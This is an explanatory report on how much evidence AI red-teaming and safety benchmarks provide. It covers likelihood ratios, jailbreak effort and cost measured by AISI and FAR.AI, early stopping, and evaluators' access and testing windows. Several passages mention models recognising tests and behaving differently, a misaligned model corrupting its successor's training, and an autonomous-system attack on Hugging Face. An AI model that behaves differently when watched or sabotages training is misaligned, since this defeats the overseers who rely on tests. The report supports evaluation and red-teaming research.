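In the earlier example of a red team with 600 hours a quarter, every flaw took exactly 200 hours to find. If 200 hours is only the average, r is 1/200. A safeguard tested for 300 hours will come out clean 22% of the time, and an equally weak one tested for 100 hours will come out clean 61% of the time. If every safeguard is this weak, the team will on average pass 0.4 of the two it tests in the quiet quarter and 3.6 of the six it tests in the busy one. To reduce the chance of a miss to 5%, the team would need to spend about 600 hours, its whole quarter, on a single safeguard.

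The 22% is the chance that a weak safeguard gets a clean result. The chance that a safeguard with a clean result is weak also depends on what share of all safeguards are weak. If half are weak and the other half have no flaw that the team could find, 18% of those with a clean result after 300 hours are weak, compared with 38% after 100 hours.

### The rarest harm a benchmark can rule out

In July 2026, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, used this reasoning to work out which safety claims a test of a given size can support. The tester compares two hypotheses. Either the model has a high harm rate, p_u, or it has an acceptable one, p_s, which Kaur usually sets at half the high rate. Before the test, the tester has some odds in mind that the rate is high. The result multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of that result under the high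 rate divided by its chance under the acceptable rate. For a clean result on n prompts, this is

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.5 doubles the odds in favour of the acceptable rate. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the high rate is 0.1%, a clean result on all 520 gives a ratio of 0.77. A tester who gave the high rate a 50% probability before the test would still give it about 44% afterwards, because a model with that rate would produce a clean result 59% of the time.

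To find the number of prompts needed, the tester chooses a target ratio τ and solves for n:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / (p_u − p_s)

The table gives Kaur's results for different high rates, with the acceptable rate always half as large.

| High harm rate | Prompts to double the odds of the acceptable rate | Prompts for a tenfold shift | Prompts for a hundredfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
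| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column to use depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the tester starts from even odds that the model is safe, a clean result justifies release only if it raises those odds a hundredfold.

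Kaur defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the most that a single result can shift the odds within a fixed budget. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't double the odds if the high rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for harms rarer than that, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. The paper doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good measurements of those rates.

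This boundary depends on choices that a tester could reasonably make differently. Setting the acceptable rate to zero would halve the number of prompts needed, so about 69 would double the odds at a 1% harm rate. Requiring the odds to shift a hundredfold instead of doubling would raise the boundary to about 9 in 100,000. Doubling the odds is weak support for releasing a model that might contribute to a catastrophe, so the hundredfold requirement seems more relevant for such harms.

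Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. On 520 prompts with a high rate of 0.1%, one failure raises the odds of the high rate by a factor of 1.54, while a clean result lowers them by a factor of 1.30. With a high rate of 1%, the clean result is the stronger evidence, but both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts. These comparisons concern how often the model causes harm. If the question is whether it can produce a dangerous output at all, one reproducible failure is almost conclusive evidence that it can, while a clean result is very weak evidence that it can't.

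### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

The likelihood ratio also applies to skilled red-teaming, with the campaign's success rates against unsafe and acceptable models in place of the harm rates. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. It then fails against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, so a clean campaign divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to reduce the odds by the same factor.

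If the campaign instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, a clean result divides the odds by only 1.5. Five clean campaigns in a row divide them by about 7.6, which is still less than one clean campaign did when only 10% of acceptable models broke. If the campaign breaks 90% of both unsafe and acceptable models, a clean result provides no evidence. The attack success rate against unsafe models is 90% in every case, so readers can't judge a clean result if a company reports only this figure. Kaur's numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real campaign.

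Testers can measure the success rate against unsafe models by running the same campaign on a model they know is unsafe. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the results. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to measure, because someone must establish that a model is acceptable. Testers who can't do this can assume the highest plausible rate, which gives a cautious estimate of how much evidence a clean result provides.

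### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites. At a harm rate of 1%, a test needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of a clean result below 5%, and seven of the eight suites had at least that many. At 0.1%, it needs 2,995, but the largest suite had 2,100.

The suites did worse at comparing models. If one model had a harm rate of 1% and another had a rate of 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference ranged from 15% to 59%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

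The audit assessed the size of the suites rather than their quality. Kaur assumed the harm rates and used only the number of prompts from each suite. The suites also measure different things. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The calculations are still useful to a developer who wants to cite a clean result on one of the suites.

A large suite can also have the wrong prompts. Kaur compared the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. That is a weakness if the developer wants to predict harm in ordinary use, but it may not matter for deliberate attacks. Kaur had no large public collection of such attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

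*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends calling a benchmark result an observed frequency rather than a probability. In one of its examples, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse about 2% of test prompts about self-harm. About 5 in 10,000 real requests are of this kind, so the estimated frequency of these failures across all use is about 1 in 100,000.

### Repeated answers and related prompts

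Most benchmarks collect only one or a few answers to each prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once. With 10,000 answers sampled per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request could also change how often a model gave a harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B did so about 1 time in 5,000 for one request, and 45% of the time for a paraphrase with much the same meaning.

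Angell and colleagues also found a method, called importance sampling, that measures rare harms with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from this altered model, and correct for the change. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as one thousandth of a failure. With this method they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

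Angell and colleagues' method is a partial way around Kaur's boundary, which assumes that testers sample the original model directly. It is only partial because it requires access to the model's weights and estimates the harm rate only for prompts the testers already have. Angell and colleagues did predict the worst harm rates on prompts they had held back, but those included paraphrases of the same requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small test sets to much larger deployments, and it also relies on the test prompts being representative of later use.

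Related prompts also weaken a clean result. Benchmark writers often produce many variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth only about 150 independent ones. The upper limit on the harm rate after a clean result would rise from about 0.6% to between 1% and 2%, depending on how the tester models the correlation.

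In red-teaming, a whole campaign counts as one trial. If an expert sends 100 messages, choosing each based on the last reply, counting them as 100 trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Even a careful count can be hard to use. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and found that 4 prompts produced at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. As Kaur points out, readers can work out the share of prompts that led to harm but not the share of responses, which is closer to what users would experience.

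### When the discovery rate changes

The formula exp(−rH) assumes that the team is as likely to find a flaw in its first hour as in its last. If the team needs 100 hours to learn how a safeguard works and then starts finding flaws at a rate of one per 200 hours, every 100-hour search will find nothing. A 300-hour search will find nothing 37% of the time, rather than the 22% that the formula gives. The correct calculation adds up the discovery rates for all the hours and uses that sum in place of rH. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) uses a bound of this form and shows that a team with a falling discovery rate will still find a flaw eventually, as long as the sum grows without limit.

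The rate of discovery can fall because the team finds the easy flaws first. Classical models of software testing treat the rate as proportional to the number of undiscovered flaws, according to *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026). The rate can also rise when search methods improve. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026), a study of the Linux kernel, found that discoveries of flaws in code eight to ten years old had increased at least as strongly as those in recent code. The old code hadn't changed, so the increase came from better detection. A clean result therefore depends on the methods used at the time, and a safeguard that passed last year may need testing again.

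Testers with enough data don't have to assume a constant rate. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) counts how many attack strategies it takes to get an AI agent to help with each of many harmful tasks. After each strategy, the paper calculates the share of remaining tasks that the agent still hasn't helped with. Multiplying these shares together gives a curve that estimates the share of tasks that withstand a given number of strategies. This method requires many comparable tasks, and the curve ends at the longest search.

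A clean result is also weaker evidence if the red team fixes flaws during the test. Suppose the team patches each flaw it finds, restarts the clock and stops after 300 clean hours in a row. Even if the patches leave the discovery rate unchanged at one per 200 hours, the team will reach 300 clean hours after about 700 hours of testing on average. The 22% chance of a clean result no longer applies, because the team keeps testing until it gets one.

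*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a stopping rule that limits the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure, and that remains valid however often testers check their results. If the tolerance is 10%, an imaginary gambler bets in each session that nothing new will appear, at odds that would be fair if the chance of something new were exactly 10%. While the true chance is above 10%, the gambler can't expect to make money and has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. The testers stop when the stake has grown that much. The full method spreads the money over bets that start at different times, so that a run of early discoveries doesn't ruin the gambler.

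On real coding sessions, the rule needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. That is a lot of testing for a modest assurance, though the chance started at only about 15% and fell slowly. The guarantee holds because finding more kinds of failure can only reduce the chance of meeting a new one, as long as the system and its tasks stay the same. Li and colleagues say the problem would be hopeless if the chance could change arbitrarily from one session to the next. Their rule also gives every failure equal weight, so it can't put an upper limit on the expected damage from a very rare catastrophe.

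If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its past trials no longer reliably predict its future ones. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of known unsafe models, but only 30% of unsafe models that recognise they are being tested. If it also breaks 10% of acceptable models, a clean result normally divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine, but by only about 1.3 if an unsafe model would recognise the test. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite test can rule out an attacker who behaves normally until after the verdict.

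### Stopping early without missing rare successes

AISI's optstop tool, which stops repeated trials early, tracks the range in which a model's true success rate probably lies. It stops the trials when that range is narrow enough (by default, 5 percentage points wide) or has almost stopped shrinking. It applies these rules both to repeated attempts at one task and to groups of tasks.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested the tool in nine settings, most of them with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each. The tool would have cut the number of planned trials by between 57% and 97% while changing the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. It does this by running fewer attempts, so it doesn't help when an attempt runs out of tokens.

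Early stopping is riskiest in a test of dangerous capabilities, where a single success may matter more than the average. In a simplified calculation, the 97% upper limit on the success rate falls below 5% after about 70 failures in a row, so the range is narrow enough to stop. But a model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 50% chance of failing 70 times in a row. Optstop therefore multiplies the width of the range by five when the estimated success rate is below 1%, so the range must narrow to one percentage point before testing stops. That would take about 350 failures in a row, and the same model would have only a 3% chance of producing them.

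The nine main tests never triggered this protection because their lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without the protection, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%. With it, the tool continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. However, this experiment applied the protection to any estimate below 10%, rather than the default 1%. The 2.7% estimate is above the default cut-off, so it is unclear whether the default settings would have prevented the early stop.

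The ranges can be too narrow. In one simulation, ranges that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, and Pilditch warns that this can also happen when success rates are close to zero. The tool also assumes that tasks arrive in random order, but evaluators have to turn on random ordering themselves in the institute's software.

When the results for a group of tasks reach the required precision, optstop skips any tasks in the group that it hasn't run. If a skipped task is the only one that represents a catastrophic attack, the evaluator may never learn whether the model could do it. Evaluators should put such tasks in a group of their own, or run all the planned attempts at them.

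## Reporting how much effort it took to break a safeguard

A result of "no universal jailbreak found" depends on the testing budget, because a longer or more skilled search might have found one. When a search succeeds, testers can also report how much work it took. Suppose one safeguard takes ten minutes to break and another takes seven hours. A team that searches for ten hours will fail both safeguards, and a team that stops after five hours will pass the second. The developer can't learn from either team's pass/fail verdicts that the second safeguard took about 40 times as long to break.

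Testers can report effort as the time to the first break, usually in hours of expert work, or as an attacker's expected cost for one working jailbreak. They can also plot the share of attacks that succeed at each level of spending. A single number is easier to quote, but a curve can show that a safeguard stops casual attackers and fails against persistent ones.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

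The best-known figure for jailbreaking effort comes from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert red-teamer searched each system for a universal jailbreak, in this case an attack that got the model to comply with a high proportion of biological misuse requests. Finding one took 10 minutes for one system and more than 7 hours for the other, about a 40-fold difference. The two jailbreaks performed similarly.

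The 10 minutes covered finding and applying a weakness that was already public, while the 7 hours included developing a new jailbreak. The figure for the weaker system therefore leaves out the work of discovering the weakness. Measures of computing power leave out this work too. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that looking up ready-made jailbreaks in a list would count as needing no compute. The 40-fold difference is still a gain for the defender, because breaking the stronger system took new work. But if the new jailbreak became public and the developer didn't fix it, the next attacker might need only 10 minutes.

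Each time also comes from a single search, so it depends partly on luck. If experts find jailbreaks at a constant average rate, as the formula for a clean search assumes, a given one of two equally strong safeguards would take at least 40 times as long to break as the other about 2% of the time, and at least five times as long about 17% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for AISI's result, but a smaller difference between two single searches would be weak evidence that one safeguard is stronger.

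The result covers only biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, the head of AISI's red team, said one model took about five hours to break for biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. The time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours among recent models from different companies. AISI also cautions that it measured whether models complied, which doesn't establish that their answers were accurate or that a novice could use them.

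### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures effort in dollars (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). To arrive at its prices, the group assembled 1,500 attacks from 67 known components. It chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer specified the other 500. An attack counted as universal if it obtained usable harmful answers to at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

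Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per subject. Attacks that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and the survivors of that stage faced all 72. The price estimate imagines an attacker who also screens cheaply before testing thoroughly:

cost of first jailbreak ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before a success × attempts per candidate

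The full formula gives a higher cost when the successful attacks are nearly identical, because an attacker then has fewer distinct ways to break the safeguard. On average, a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These prices depend heavily on how the attacker spends money. A chemical-weapons jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost an estimated $102 with the quick screen and $719 without it. The estimates for a cyber jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro were $581 and about $6,200. The models ranked in the same order under all the settings the researchers tried, so the prices are better for comparing models than for predicting what a particular attacker would pay. The prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

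For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood every attack, FAR.AI could give only a lower bound of about $14,200 per subject. The bound comes from the rule of three. If 1,000 random candidates include no universal jailbreak, a pool of that size would contain at most about three on average, so an attacker should expect to pay for at least a third of the pool before finding one. The random search also found no universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the same bound applies to those results. Because the bound reflects the size of the test, it can't be used to rank the safeguards that passed.

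### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of July 13, 2026, days after its release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, reports the results of AISI's attacks on the model's safeguards before launch. Those results seem to contradict FAR.AI's.

| | FAR.AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | After launch | Several rounds before launch |
| Access | Ordinary paid access | The safety monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live classifier labels |
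| Method | 1,500 attacks fixed in advance | Repeated rounds of attack and repair |
| Subjects with reported results | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, cyber | Cyber |
| What the model had to do | Answer in text | Tasks including long pieces of work as an agent |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | Found in every round, often within hours |

Subject matter explains little of the difference, because both groups tested cyber requests. The results don't conflict on biology, since OpenAI reports universal jailbreaks from AISI only in the cyber domain. AISI's jailbreaks could also keep the model working through long hacking tasks, which is harder than getting a single text answer.

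A larger budget doesn't explain it either. FAR.AI's first screen alone made 60,000 attempts on each model. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to about 80 years on one A100 chip, on its own automated search for universal jailbreaks. The best jailbreak from that search initially solved 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, compared with about 84% for the model without safeguards. After OpenAI added more protections, the jailbreak solved none. OpenAI gives no comparable percentage for AISI's jailbreaks, but says they appeared to preserve the model's abilities on public hacking benchmarks.

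Skill matters a great deal. In FAR.AI's test, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those chosen by an expert red-teamer. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. Expert selection therefore made success about 12 times as likely against Grok and 26 times as likely against Gemini. But none of the expert's 500 attacks was universal against GPT-5.6 Sol, so skill in choosing attacks beforehand wasn't enough against that model. Timm and colleagues deliberately excluded methods that adjust an attack in response to the target, although they say these can be particularly effective against the strongest models.

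AISI's testers could adjust their attacks, and their access gave them unusually good information for doing so. They saw live classifier labels, which showed immediately how the safeguards had judged an attempt and which OpenAI says real attackers wouldn't see. The testers' skill at adapting attacks and their privileged access together most likely explain the different results. Neither document reports a test in which AISI's team had only ordinary access, so it is impossible to tell how much each factor contributed. A developer could find out by giving ordinary access to one team and privileged access to another of similar skill, then comparing how long each takes to first break the safeguards.

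Repairs may account for part of the difference. By launch, OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks that AISI had reported, so FAR.AI attacked a better-defended version. AISI still expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. The two groups' results also differed for the previous model, GPT-5.5. AISI developed a universal cyber jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder, while FAR.AI's prepared attacks produced none. A configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well OpenAI's final repairs to GPT-5.5 worked.

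Errors in FAR.AI's grading probably explain little. Its automated graders missed about 11% of the genuine cyber jailbreaks in a sample checked by people. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 85% of the cyber requests to be scored at the 75% threshold, so the test might have missed an attack that worked on, say, 80%. But when people checked 100 of GPT-5.5's responses, they found no genuine jailbreaks.

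The two results are compatible. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted prepared attacks that broke two of its competitors, but experts who could adapt their attacks and had inside information broke it within hours. FAR.AI's $14,200 figure therefore doesn't apply to every method of breaking the model. Six hours of an expert's time, which is what AISI needed for GPT-5.5, would cost $900 at $150 an hour, plus tools and computing.

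### The work factor

In classical security, the work factor is the amount of computation needed to break a system. Trying keys at random against a cipher with a 128-bit key takes about 2¹²⁷ guesses on average, and each extra bit doubles that number. An attacker could in principle break the cipher this way, but none has enough computing power to do it.

Cryptographers also assume that attackers know how the system works, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle. This supports giving testers details such as the policy wording, since a determined attacker might eventually learn them. It doesn't require giving testers live classifier labels, which are feedback from the running system rather than knowledge of its design. A test with those labels may overstate what an outsider could do in the same number of hours.

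Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply the work factor to language models. They count the computing operations an attack uses, including those for running the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and the judge that decides whether the attack has worked. When a model with N parameters processes L tokens, the count is approximately

operations ≈ 2 × N × L

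Some attacks also run calculations backwards through the model, and these count double. The researchers then plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average compute used per request. They summarise each curve by the compute at which success first reaches 50%.

They tried three published attacks on ten small open models, allowing ten steps per request. The table shows some of their results on 200 harmful requests, with compute in trillions of operations.

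| Model | Cheapest attack: success | Cheapest attack: compute to reach 50% | Most expensive attack: success | Most expensive attack: compute to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 8 | 99% | 20 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 94% | 23 | 73% | 400 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 86% | 21 | 36% | Never reached |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, with extra safety training | 83% | 25 | 67% | 189 |

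With the most compute-intensive attack, the larger Qwen2.5 model took 20 times as much compute to break as the smaller one, but with the least intensive attack it took only 2.8 times as much. An attacker who can choose will use the least intensive attack, so 2.8 is the better guide to how much harder the larger model is to break. A report that covered only the most intensive attack would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

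Extra safety training slightly increased the compute needed to break Qwen3 with the least compute-intensive attack, but made the model much easier to break with the most compute-intensive one. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to training on ordinary-language attacks, which the second attack doesn't resemble. The compute needed can also change during a model's development. In the Tulu 3 family, the amount needed for the least compute-intensive attack to reach 50% fell by about half between the first stage of training after the base model and the last. A developer who tested the early version and released the final one would have overstated the effort needed to break it.

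A larger budget doesn't always help the attacker. When the researchers prepared an attack on one small model and used it against a larger one, the success rate levelled off at about 15%. A score at a single budget can't show this levelling off. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, reports the chance of breaking a model's safeguards in one attempt. For help with chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every further attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Gemini. The true numbers of attempts could be higher if attempts tend to fail for the same reason, or lower if attackers learn from their failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card plots results against the attacker's budget, but only for the model without its full set of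 safeguards.

The comparison with ciphers has limits. Even the slowest attack in the study by Ehghaghi and colleagues took at most ten hours on one GPU for 200 requests, or three minutes per request, which would deter hardly any attacker. The study didn't cover frontier models or attacks designed around a particular defence. The effort a known attack takes is also only an upper limit on what an attacker needs, because somebody may find an easier one. The same is true of ciphers, but cryptographers have had decades to look for shortcuts in the major ones.

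### Comparing hours between teams

A safeguard that takes one team seven hours to break may take another team two hours and a beginner a month. Davies calls the time to break a model a "pretty rough metric", and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

OpenAI says that outside red-teamers who return for successive launches build up knowledge and techniques. If a team becomes twice as fast while the safeguards become four times as hard to break, its recorded time will only double. A trend based on one team's hours can therefore understate the improvement in safeguards, although real attackers may be learning too. To avoid this, a new team could attack both the old and the new safeguard, with half its members starting on each. Using identical attacks, as FAR.AI did, makes models easier to compare but leaves out the adaptive work that seems to matter most against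 strong safeguards. Given these difficulties, a 40-fold difference in hours deserves attention, but a difference between five and seven hours doesn't.

Counting only staff hours leaves out the work done by automated tools. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's red team using custom software to send thousands of prompts to a model. Counting only computing operations, as Ehghaghi and colleagues do, leaves out staff time.

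Suppose one team breaks a safeguard with six hours of work and $100 of computing, and another does it with one hour of work and $2,000 of computing. If staff time costs $150 an hour, the first break cost $1,000 and the second $2,150, so the faster break cost more. Testers should report staff time and computing separately, because wages and computing prices change and readers may want to recalculate the total. They should also report the cost of building their tools, since an attacker may be able to reuse those tools or may have to build them from scratch.

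A safeguard offers less protection if attackers can get better automated tools, so a figure for the effort needed to break it can go out of date, just as a clean result can.

### When the figure becomes a target

When effort figures are published, developers may improve the figures more than the safeguards. UKTN (2025) summarised AISI's result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. A developer who wanted a similar headline could strengthen only its biological safeguards and leave its safeguards on other subjects breakable in ten minutes. Qwen3's extra safety training shows that preparing for some attacks can leave a model weaker against others, even when nobody is trying to manipulate a score.

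A developer's own test set carries a similar risk. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, and OpenAI says external testing also found Astra more robust. But OpenAI chose the tests, and the percentages don't measure how much longer an attacker would need to break Astra's safeguards.

Testers can make a figure harder to game by keeping some requests and attacks secret, changing them between rounds, and reporting the weakest subject as well as the strongest. For the model that Davies described, they would report both the ten minutes and the five hours. FAR.AI treats its test as a minimum standard, says that passing it doesn't guarantee security, and plans to revise the attacks. Developers who prepare for the published attacks will at least block ones that are already easy to obtain.

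Timm and colleagues warn that malicious users blocked by one model could switch to another, and published jailbreak costs might help them choose. FAR.AI shared its full findings with the companies before publication and left operational details out of the public version. The weak safeguards themselves are a larger problem than publishing the costs. If Grok 4.5 is capable enough for an attacker's purposes, a universal jailbreak costs about $58, regardless of how much it would cost to break GPT-5.6 Sol.

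## Giving evaluators enough time and access

AISI's team attacked GPT-5.6 Sol with privileged access, while FAR.AI had only the access any customer could buy. Developers set these terms, which limit what evaluators can conclude. The terms include how long the testing window is, when it starts and who can extend it, as well as which version of the model evaluators receive and how much of it they can see.

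### How a testing window works

During training, developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints. Testing an early checkpoint gives evaluators more time before release, but the results may not hold for the released version because later training may change the model's abilities or behaviour. Testing the final checkpoint avoids that problem but usually leaves less time. If developers provide both, evaluators can do most of their work on the early checkpoint and repeat the most important tests on the final one. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates.

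A capability test needs a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. A red team needs the version with its safeguards in place. METR (2026) received both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

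An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can show that the model did something dangerous, but will have trouble interpreting good behaviour. Suppose a model behaves well in 500 test scenarios, but its chain of thought shows that it suspected a test in 400 of them. The result is then much weaker evidence of how the model behaves in real use, and an evaluator who couldn't read the chain of thought wouldn't know that. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including "white-box" access to a model's internal workings.

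In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) weigh evaluators' need for access against developers' concerns about privacy and security. Every additional person with deep access could leak information. Evaluators also have reason to keep private test sets from developers, because a developer who sees the questions could train later models on them, and the test would lose its value.

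The length of the testing window matters because evaluators spend much of it on work other than testing. If five red-teamers need six working days to set up their tools and four to analyse the results, a 20-day window leaves ten days for attacks, or 400 person-hours. A 12-day window leaves two days, or 80 person-hours, so shortening the window by 40% cuts testing time by 80%. If the team finds flaws in a weak safeguard at an average rate of one per 200 person-hours, the chance that it finds none rises from 14% to 67%.

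A late start has the same effect. If the developer counts 20 days from the date in the contract, but the team's login doesn't work until the fourth day, the team has 280 hours for attacks instead of 400. Replacing the model halfway through can take away even more time, because the team may have to repeat finished tests. A fair count would include only the time when evaluators have working access to the version they are supposed to test.

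Somebody also has to decide what happens if time runs out before the tests are finished. If only the developer can extend the window, evaluators have to ask for more time from the company whose launch they would be delaying. If the company refuses, they can still publish what they found, but they should list the unfinished tests so that readers don't assume the model passed them.

### Why testing the final version can come too late

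In 2025, METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release, less than it had for the earlier o1. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR expected that more effort to elicit the models' capabilities would produce higher scores, so its results were lower bounds. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. It also says it has supported independent testing of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and that outside teams apply their own methods.

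METR added that testing capabilities before deployment was not enough "by itself" to manage risk. More time for testing wouldn't address that objection if testing still began only at the end of development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the fullest case that testing only the final checkpoint comes too late. Its main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI platform Hugging Face. The attack happened much earlier in development, so no test of a final checkpoint could have caught it.

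Apollo gives three reasons why testing a model's final checkpoint is not enough. First, some of the worst risks arise while a company is using the model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model could try to corrupt the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring software covers every use and how staff respond to a warning. Third, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo concludes that evaluators should work inside the company, with access equivalent to an employee's.

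The point about timing is hard to dispute, since a test can't prevent something that has already happened. It supports earlier testing, but a developer could arrange that by sending checkpoints to outside evaluators during training. Apollo's second reason is the main argument for putting evaluators inside the company, because an outsider with access to the model can't see how staff handle alerts. Apollo has an interest in the outcome, as it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Final tests are still necessary, because developers often add or change safeguards late and evaluators can test the finished protections only near the end.

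UK AISI describes testing at intervals across a model's life, whenever the risk may have increased meaningfully. A test might follow when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks, when a developer adds a tool such as web search, or when outside researchers find a better way to draw out a model's abilities. Evaluators would then need several shorter testing windows, and set-up time would matter more in each unless they could keep their access and tools in place between them.

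### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

Developers accepted much of Apollo's argument in September 2026, at least in principle. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies committed to such access across training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo warned that the arrangement might achieve little if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that OpenAI announced the plan on September 22 but named no partners and set no terms.

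In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company says that, depending on what each assessment needs, the assessors get access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

The four have different jobs. METR's is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, thinks this makes Goodfire's work look more like a contractor's than an assessor's.

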